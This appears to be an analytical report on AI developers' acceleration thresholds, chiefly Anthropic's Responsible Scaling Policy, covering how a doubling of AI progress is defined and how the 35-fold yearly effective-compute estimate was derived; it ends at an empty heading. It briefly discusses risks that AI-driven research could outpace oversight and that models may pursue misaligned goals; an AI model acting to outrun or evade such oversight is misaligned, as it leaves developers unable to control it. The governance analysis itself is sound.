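# The Past Rates of Progress Behind AI Acceleration Thresholds

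## What an acceleration threshold is and what follows from crossing one

An acceleration threshold is a point, defined in an AI developer's safety framework, at which AI progress reaches a stated multiple of its rate in some past period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written one. Anthropic's has the most compact wording. It appears in the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would trigger the threshold once it determined that one of its models could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on frameworks of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

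Anyone applying an acceleration threshold must first settle the unit of progress, the reference period, the multiple of the past rate, how long the speed-up must last, and what must have caused it.

The unit of progress is the hardest part of a threshold to define. "AI progress" could mean growth in the computation behind the largest models, gains on tests of ability, or the output of research teams, and these can grow at different rates. In April, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy updates that readers could take the February phrase to mean either a doubling of progress in overall capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and explained that it meant capabilities. The difference matters because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run their experiments.

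The reference rate is the speed of progress during the reference period, which counts as normal. "2018 – 2024" covers six years if it runs from early 2018 to early 2024, and seven if both end years count in full. Progress may also have been uneven, in which case two slow years would set a lower threshold than two fast ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, avoided both ambiguities by specifying the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. The shorter 2026 wording doesn't specify an average or when in 2018 and 2024 the period starts and ends.

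Compressing two years of progress into one is a multiple of two, whereas OpenAI chose five. A year doesn't have to pass before the threshold is met, because the model only has to be one that "could" compress that progress into "a single year". In 2025 Anthropic accepted either an observed or a projected speed-up, and the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the phrase "observe or expect". A developer that relies on projection can act earlier than one that waits to observe a speed-up after it has happened, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check.

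The rate of progress can also double without a model causing it, for example because a company buys several times more chips. The February wording makes the model the cause but doesn't specify how much of the speed-up it has to account for. The heading in the 2025 text refers to a model's ability to cause acceleration, but the detailed test beneath it covers only how fast the effective compute of the world's most capable model is growing, whatever the reason. By July 2026 Anthropic required it to be plausible that automated research or engineering accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity.

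### Why developers draw a line around speed

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe something a model can do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A threshold on the pace of progress concerns how soon models will reach all the others. Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024 because AI research capabilities could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". It also thought these capabilities might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites a similar worry, that risks would emerge faster than the company could identify and mitigate them through its oversight practices, including risks to human control of the AI system.

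Suppose a company needs twelve months to build defences against some dangerous capability, and expects that capability to arrive in eighteen. At the ordinary pace, the defences are ready six months early. If the pace of progress doubles, the capability arrives in nine months and the defences are three months late.

This assumes that work on safeguards does not speed up by the same factor. Some of it probably will, and Anthropic plans to have AI systems search its own development logs for security threats. But other parts take a fixed amount of time. An outside reviewer who has 30 days to comment on a risk assessment will still want all 30. In its paperwork for a public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that AI-assisted research could speed up model development beyond the company's capacity to develop, test and implement safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach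 the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report of November 2026. Anthropic also admitted in the paperwork that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly.

### Computation, efficiency and effective compute

Developers train a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations that adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training computation is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training computation generally produces a more capable model but requires more chips and electricity.

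Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computation to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods took 10^24 operations to reach some test score and this year's take half as many, efficiency has doubled. Post-training enhancements are gains that come after the main training run: fine-tuning (further training on selected material), access to tools, better prompts, and software that lets a model work through a long task in steps. The two together make up software progress, which is all progress that does not come from more computation.

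Effective compute measures training computation and better algorithms on one scale. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute increases K-fold when performance improves as much as it would if the developer trained the baseline model with K times the computation. So a model trained with four times its predecessor's computation, using methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute.

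The unit is convenient because better methods and more chips count the same way. It is also hard to measure, because someone has to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to match the new model, and for a large jump nobody has trained a model with the old methods at that scale to check the estimate. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question". It had no metric for post-training enhancements, and scheduled its safety tests by the number of months over which they had accumulated. It still included an informal estimate for them in the 35-fold yearly growth on which it based its 2025 threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic adopted aggregate capabilities as its unit, meaning the overall ability of models across many tasks, whatever inputs produced it.

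### Why twice as fast does not mean twice the factor

Effective compute grows by multiplication. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then after two years it has grown by g × g, and after m years by g^m. A developer that fits m years of progress into one year therefore sees a one-year factor of g^m. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, the same fact is

log(g^m) = m × log(g)

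so the yearly growth on that scale is exactly m times what it was.

If g = 10 and m = 2, the quantity ordinarily goes from 1 to 10 in one year and from 10 to 100 in the next. Two years of progress in one year therefore means applying the yearly factor twice, which gives a 100-fold rise. Doubling the factor would give only a 20-fold rise, which is about 1.3 years of ordinary progress, because the base-10 logarithm of 20 is about 1.3. A company that set its threshold at 20 would cross it when progress was only about 30 per cent faster than usual.

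Anthropic gives a similar example in a footnote. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means growth of roughly 81-fold in a year. The example also implies that if AI speeds up research on methods but doesn't affect the supply of chips, so that computation still grows threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three years of efficiency gains in one, so progress on methods has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

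Errors in the reference rate compound in the same way. If the true yearly factor is 10 and a developer estimates 20, it will set the threshold at 400 instead of 100. None of this applies to a unit that rises by addition. On a test index that climbs a steady number of points each year, two years of progress in one year is twice the usual yearly points.

### What crossing the line triggers

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tied safeguards to the threshold. For a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", it required at least its ASL-4 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) and thought it might need something stronger. The ASL-4 standard would protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic also expected to require an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the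 most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic committed to the security requirement but only expected to produce the written case. It had not yet defined ASL-4 security, though it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In a footnote, it reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and this put the world at serious risk.

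The February 2026 rewrite made the link between thresholds and safeguards less strict. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Security against the strongest plausible attackers, roughly SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, became one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's plans for itself included ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and internal testers who outperform the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes at finding ways around its safeguards. Some of this work went ahead without any threshold being crossed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the internal testing goal, which covered safeguards against chemical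 and biological weapons, as complete on 6 October 2026.

Under the 2026 policy, a model that meets the threshold gets the label "highly capable", and the label carries two kinds of duty.

One is external review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must put it through a full outside review if it covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted when the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's own leadership or oversight bodies decide whether that is the case. The reviewer sees a version with only legally necessary redactions, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its findings, including its opinion of the redactions.

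An early case is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked from a private version of the August report and other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, and METR could disclose whether it had. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed.

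The other duty is to delay, and it depends on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make the same kind of argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall level of risk reduction.

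Neither commitment applies in a close race if even one rival is careless, which is arguably when a delay would matter most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause in other circumstances. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic will "strongly consider" doing so, but it does not promise to.

A case soon arose that these duties fit awkwardly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The delay commitments extend to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so an expectation may be enough to trigger them. But the mandatory review applies only to reports that cover highly capable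 models, and a report covers models that already exist. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic did postpone a training run at the end of that month. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the company's next model. Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and security and that no incident had prompted it. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would struggle to show the clear lead that its first delay commitment requires, and the postponement looks more like a voluntary step than something it was obliged to do.

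OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a stricter rule on paper. At its High level for AI self-improvement, where a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, OpenAI requires stronger security controls. At the Critical level, which includes its acceleration threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards can be specified before they work, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI also requires Critical systems to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release those systems.

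That rule also has an exception. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system at the same level without comparable safeguards. It would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

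## How Anthropic arrived at a 35-fold yearly rate for 2018–2024

Anthropic first put a number on its acceleration threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The threshold would be met if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model rose, or was projected to rise, as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated that average at 35-fold a year, so two years of progress would be 35², which it rounded to about 1,000-fold.

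In version 2.0, the acceleration test was one of two ways for a model to reach a single AI research threshold. The other was being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic split these into separate thresholds and called the acceleration test AI R&D-5. It kept the test's wording but raised the minimum security standard from ASL-3, which protects against theft by non-state attackers, to ASL-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic had already expected to need more than ASL-3 if progress accelerated dramatically. Version 2.2, of May 2025, changed neither the test nor the minimum.

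Anthropic did not plan to measure a 1,000-fold rise while its models were still weak. Under all three versions, it could rule the threshold out by showing that a model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. The policy also called for comprehensive testing once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested that way. The frontier's effective compute quadruples about every five months at 35-fold a year, and would quadruple about every ten weeks at 1,000-fold a year.

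### The footnote behind the figure

In a footnote, Anthropic multiplies three estimates of yearly growth: 4.2 for the training computation of frontier models, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for post-training enhancements. The product is

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.28

and its square is about 1,245. (Squaring the rounded 35 gives 1,225.) Rounding this down to 1,000 looks like a large cut, but a 1,000-fold rise is still 1.94 years of progress at that rate.

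On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for about 40 per cent of the yearly growth, efficiency for 29 per cent and post-training enhancements for 31 per cent. Anthropic had a research paper for the efficiency figure but no published source for the post-training figure, which contributes slightly more to the total.

Over six years, these rates multiply computation by about 5,500, efficiency by 480 and post-training gains by 730, for a combined factor of nearly two billion. If the estimates are right, a developer using the methods of early 2018 would have needed about 350,000 times as much computation to match the best model of early 2024. Nobody can test this directly, so the 35-fold yearly rate is only as reliable as the evidence for each factor.

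### Training computation

The 4.2 comes from *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch had estimates of training computation for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use. Epoch classed a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten for training computation when it came out.

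Epoch plotted the logarithm of training computation against release date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the yearly growth factors. To see how much the slopes depended on which models were in the sample, it resampled the models 1,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

A single line for the whole period gives growth of 5.3-fold a year, but a line with one bend fits much better. The bend fits best at the start of 2018, though it could plausibly lie anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. After the bend, growth is 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The bend may be why Anthropic's reference period starts in 2018, although the policy gives no reason. If so, the period leaves out the faster years before growth slowed.

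Epoch AI warned that the result was sensitive to several choices. It had left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems, because most of their computation went into simulating games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year, or 4.35-fold if the trend line can jump as well as change slope. Notable language models alone grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, which Epoch attributed to the field catching up with the rest of AI. After the largest language models caught up around mid-2020, their growth slowed to about 5-fold a year. Epoch has since repeated that figure with an interval of 4 to 6.

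Other choices matter less. For the period since 2010, defining the frontier as anything from the top five to the top twenty models keeps the growth rate between 5.15 and 5.44. In a later analysis, Epoch AI got very similar results with start years of 2017, 2018 and 2019.

Epoch also projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Fourfold yearly growth would bring training compute to about 10^25 operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google DeepMind unveiled Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This is more a consistency check than a forecast, because the growth rate came from data that extended past both releases. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have projected growth between 3-fold and 7-fold a year.

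Even so, this is the best measured of the three factors. Its published interval would move Anthropic's threshold only between about 910 and 1,690.

### Algorithmic efficiency

It is harder to estimate how fast methods improve, because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered results, mostly from published papers, for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and could use about 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

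They started from a known scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no amount of scaling would remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. On its own, this formula predicts the same error for a model from 2014 and a model from 2022 if they have the same size and data. The researchers therefore let the calendar year act as if it enlarged both quantities. A model published in year Y behaves as though it had

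N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a fixed reference year and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods improve. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the doubling time for efficiency as a whole, T, follows from the doubling times for parameters and data:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, efficiency would double every 8 months.

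The researchers also found a doubling time of about eight months. At that rate, efficiency grows by 2^(12/8), or 2.83-fold, in a year, which matches Anthropic's figure of 2.8. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the errors of models left out of the fit, and their preferred version explained about 91 per cent of the variation. But a formula can predict errors well and still be wrong about how much parameters, data and methods each contributed. The combined yearly gain in the use of parameters and data was statistically distinguishable from zero, but neither gain was on its own.

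They also tried a more direct method, picking an older model and measuring how much less computation later models needed to match it. Efficiency doubled every 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the reference, 6.9 months with DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Efficiency therefore grew between 1.7-fold and 4.1-fold a year, depending only on the choice of reference model.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. Epoch AI's summary, which Anthropic's footnote links to, still shows that outdated interval. In the version for the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2024, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of about 8 months but widened the interval to around 2 to 22 months, even though they lowered the confidence level to 90 per cent. Their preferred formula now gave a doubling time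 of 6.1 months, which would raise efficiency growth to 3.9-fold a year and Anthropic's threshold to about 2,400. They were sceptical of the fastest doubling times in their results and reported them for transparency.

Anthropic kept the 2.8 in both of its 2025 updates. It had little reason to change the number, since the headline figure was still about 8 months, but it did not mention the uncertainty in its footnote. Later estimates are no closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two estimates, of about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, whereas MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for matching existing capabilities.

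### Post-training enhancements

For its informal estimate of post-training gains, Anthropic cites no study and gives no range or method.

The closest published basis is a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviews five kinds of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would have improved performance by the same amount. The gain was more than 5-fold for most of the techniques and more than 20-fold for some. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run.

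Anthropic evidently knew of this survey, because the company's October 2024 policy links to it in the rules on when to test models. The footnote on the 35-fold rate does not cite the survey, which could not have supplied the number directly because it measures the gain from each technique, not how fast such gains accumulate each year.

Threefold yearly growth over six years comes to 729-fold. Four techniques would produce that gain if each were worth a little over 5-fold and their effects multiplied in full, which doesn't seem excessive for six years of work. But Davidson and colleagues found that different techniques help with different tasks, so a tool that makes a model better at looking up facts may add nothing to a prompt that makes it better at arithmetic. Based on the survey, a yearly factor of 3 is a reasonable guess, but so is 2 or 5.

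### How errors in the factors move the threshold

The table below changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at Anthropic's values. The 1,000-fold threshold is rounded, so the last column gives the number of years of ordinary progress it would represent under each changed assumption. A value of 2 means exactly twice the normal pace.

| Assumption | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Years of ordinary progress in a 1,000-fold rise |
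|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures | 35 | 1,245 | 1.9 |
| Computation grows 3.6-fold a year | 30 | 910 | 2.0 |
| Computation grows 4.9-fold a year | 41 | 1,690 | 1.9 |
| Efficiency doubles every 14 months | 23 | 520 | 2.2 |
| Efficiency doubles every 5 months | 67 | 4,400 | 1.6 |
| Efficiency doubles every 22 months | 18 | 340 | 2.4 |
| Efficiency doubles every 2 months | 806 | 650,000 | 1.0 |
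| Post-training gains grow 2-fold a year | 24 | 550 | 2.2 |
| Post-training gains grow 5-fold a year | 59 | 3,460 | 1.7 |
| No post-training gains | 12 | 138 | 2.8 |

In the column for two years of growth, the threshold looks almost arbitrary. It ranges from 520 to 4,400 with the efficiency interval as first published, and from 340 to 650,000 with the revised interval. Leaving out post-training gains divides the threshold by nine.

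The last column is more reassuring, and I think it is the better guide because the test is meant to detect a doubling of pace.

Under the efficiency interval as first published, a 1,000-fold rise in one year means progress at 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary pace. Only in extreme cases does the threshold fail to distinguish acceleration from ordinary progress. If efficiency doubled every two months, an ordinary year would bring an 806-fold rise, barely below the threshold.

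### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the factors assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth the same at every scale of computation, but the gain can be larger at larger scales. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to it reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. Part of the gain in efficiency therefore came from the growth in computation.

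This matters for the 35-fold rate because the efficiency estimate comes mostly from small models. About 80 per cent of the models in the sample with known training computation used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, while Gemini Ultra used about 5,000 times the upper figure. If methods help more at large scale, as the Chinchilla rule does, 2.8 is too low for the frontier. It could also be too high, because better methods and bigger budgets arrived together. Some of the gains that the formula attributes to methods may have come from scale, in which case the product includes them twice.

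Double counting between efficiency and post-training is less of a concern, because Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training enhancements. Some overlap could remain in training data, since their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. The larger problem is that the two factors are measured on different tasks. The 2.8 is for predicting text, whereas post-training enhancements mostly show up in tasks such as programming and mathematics, so a factor of 3 on those tasks need not equal a factor of 3 in text prediction.

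The 35-fold rate also includes post-training gains, which the policy's own definition of effective compute leaves out. In version 2.0, Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model. Under that definition, it ordinarily grows about 12-fold a year, but the threshold is based on 35-fold growth. Progress would have to run at 2.8 times its usual pace to reach 1,000-fold, so a doubling of the pace would fall short of the threshold. Anthropic may have intended a broader meaning here, but it didn't put one in the policy.

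### Whether an average describes any one year

The 35-fold rate combines an average for computation from about 2018 to May 2024 with an average for efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues split their efficiency data at various years from 2016 to 2020 to see whether the pace had changed. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. Efficiency may therefore have grown somewhat faster in Anthropic's reference period than the long average suggests, though Ho and colleagues caution that they have too little data to detect modest changes and that their method gives no reliable figures for short periods.

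Individual discoveries also make progress uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinchilla scaling law was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to almost two years. The transformer appeared in June 2017, a few months before the reference period begins, but developers were still adopting it well into that period.

Post-training gains were probably the most uneven, because the techniques in the 2023 survey were recent at the time. In the extreme case where the whole 729-fold gain came in the last two years, effective compute would have grown about 12-fold a year until early 2022 and nearly 320-fold a year after that. The six-year average would still be 35-fold, but progress only a fifth faster than in 2022–2024 would cross the 1,000-fold line.

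The test also applies to a single model, the most capable in the world, while the growth rate for computation describes a trend across the top ten. If one company held the lead and released a new model every two years, each model would, at the average rate, have about 1,245 times the effective compute of the last. A twelve-month period would meet the threshold if it included a release and would otherwise show no progress. Actual progress is smoother because several companies take turns in the lead, but the policy has no rule for distinguishing an acceleration from an unusually large release.

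## How other periods and newer estimates move the threshold

Anthropic's 1,000-fold threshold comes from multiplying three yearly growth rates and squaring the result, so a different estimate of any rate changes the threshold. If training computation grows 5-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, effective compute grows 42-fold a year and the threshold becomes 1,764-fold. If training computation still grows 4.2-fold but algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold instead of 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 76-fold a year and the threshold becomes about 5,700-fold. Both replacement figures come from research that Anthropic either could not have used in October 2024 or chose not to use.

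### Computation since 2020 and since 2024

The estimate of 4.2-fold yearly growth covers AI models of every kind since 2018. For the five largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 5-fold yearly growth. Moving the start of the reference period from 2018 to 2020 would raise the threshold by about 40 per cent, though some of the increase comes from counting only language models. Epoch's interval of 4 to 6 gives a threshold of between about 1,130 and 2,540.

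The dashboard also lists total growth since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold. Growth of 5-fold a year would take 5.7 years to reach that total, which suggests that the trend line ends in 2025 and includes little or no data from 2026.

A reference period that starts in 2024 is harder to measure, because few of the largest training runs have a public estimate. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about ten times as many operations as training Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra of December 2023, so the largest known training run grew 4.3-fold a year over those 19 months. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, growth since Gemini Ultra averaged 2.4-fold a year. With Anthropic's other two factors unchanged, the threshold is about 1,300 if the period ends in July 2025 and about 420 if it ends a year later.

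Part of this flattening was real. OpenAI used to increase training computation about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, which would have taken GPT-5 to around 2 × 10^27 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected growth to return to its trend afterwards, "though perhaps not for long". More computation also did not guarantee a better model in this period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

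OpenAI's frontier appears to go backwards between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 if measured only by training computation. Effective compute avoids this error by also counting software progress, but the whole gain then comes from an estimate of that progress.

Epoch AI also reports on the same dashboard that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would put Anthropic's threshold at 441. Chip sales are only a rough guide to training compute, because a developer can buy a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world has. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, after which total chip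 production would limit them more directly.

### Newer estimates of efficiency

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated efficiency from what models can do instead of how well they predict text. (Ho also led the 2024 study that supplied Anthropic's 2.8.) The researchers gave each model a single capability score, C, that combines its results on many benchmarks, and assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

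C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computation, and b is how good its methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Three families had enough published results: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They could then calculate b for other models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of

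e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year.

This result depends heavily on 12 models from one company. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4-fold a year, which would put Anthropic's threshold at 2,500, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, which would put it at 63,500. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their scores, and got about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

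The 6 may not belong in Anthropic's formula next to a separate factor of 3 for post-training enhancements. In the equation, b includes everything other than training computation that raises a model's score, such as better fine-tuning. The 6 therefore already includes some post-training gains, and multiplying by 3 counts them twice. If it includes all of them, the yearly rate is 4.2 × 6, or about 25, and the threshold is 635. So the same estimate can make the threshold more than four times as high as Anthropic's or about half as high, depending on how much of the post-training gain it already includes.

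Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 2.8 figure by experiment. The 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older techniques one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that processes text one token at a time), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

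Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes more computation. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, which both become more valuable with scale, contributed 88 per cent of that gain, measured logarithmically. Much of what the 2024 study measured as steady invention may therefore have come from developers spending more on a few inventions they already had.

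The extrapolation is long because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. The study leaves out post-training, so Anthropic's separate factor of 3 for it can be kept here. This gives progress of 26-fold a year and a threshold of 700.

A more basic problem in the same experiments is that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline model. If a developer trains a series of transformers of one modern type, each with more computation than the last, efficiency appears to grow 63 per cent a year compared with the LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the modern type is twice as efficient at every scale. Anthropic defined effective compute relative to a baseline model, so an assessor using a 2017 baseline and another using a 2023 baseline could report different growth for the same models.

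*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI opinion newsletter, reviews these estimates, several of which its writer worked on. He puts software progress at about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. He finds the evidence poor but thinks growth of several-fold a year is likely, because quite different methods agree on it. One simple comparison supports the lower part of his range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies yearly gains of 2-fold to 5-fold.

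He also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, the newer methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look broadly similar. Better training data may account for much of the difference. That would not matter for Anthropic's test, which counts any improvement in performance, but it makes the 2.8 harder to interpret as a measure of algorithmic progress.

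*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 4-fold yearly estimate, a guess that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in 2025. The threshold would be about 2,540 if he meant efficiency alone, or 282 if he meant all software progress.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates come from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing level of ability with less computation. Anthropic's test concerns the world's most capable model, so the relevant rate is frontier progress, or how much the best model improves because of better methods.

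Catching up to the frontier is usually easier than advancing it. A developer can train a smaller model on a strong model's outputs, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of the computation. That is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but the smaller model was still slightly worse, so it did not advance the frontier. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible. For these reasons, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. MIRI included them, arguing that anyone catching up will use distillation.

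MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, it identified the models that reached the level with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the required computation fell. The median rate of decline across the levels was 16-fold a year. The average, giving more weight to levels with more data, was nearly 60-fold a year. As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, performed better, and used about a tenth of the computation.

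Estimates for individual score levels range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the computation needed. If the first model to reach a level used an unusually large amount of computation, it can create an apparent gain that no invention explains. Grok 3, for instance, was the first to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, reached it with far less computation. Removing Grok 3 and another unusually large model lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. After considering other studies too, MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. A critic in the comments, who thought the method unreliable, still predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one high score level.

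These estimates include the gains from post-training but generally leave out the computation it uses. They also use each reasoning model's best score, regardless of how much computation the model uses to answer. Both choices make recent models appear to need less computation than they do. Putting 16 or 60 into Anthropic's formula therefore probably overstates the threshold, and including a separate factor of 3 would overstate it further.

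### The recomputed thresholds

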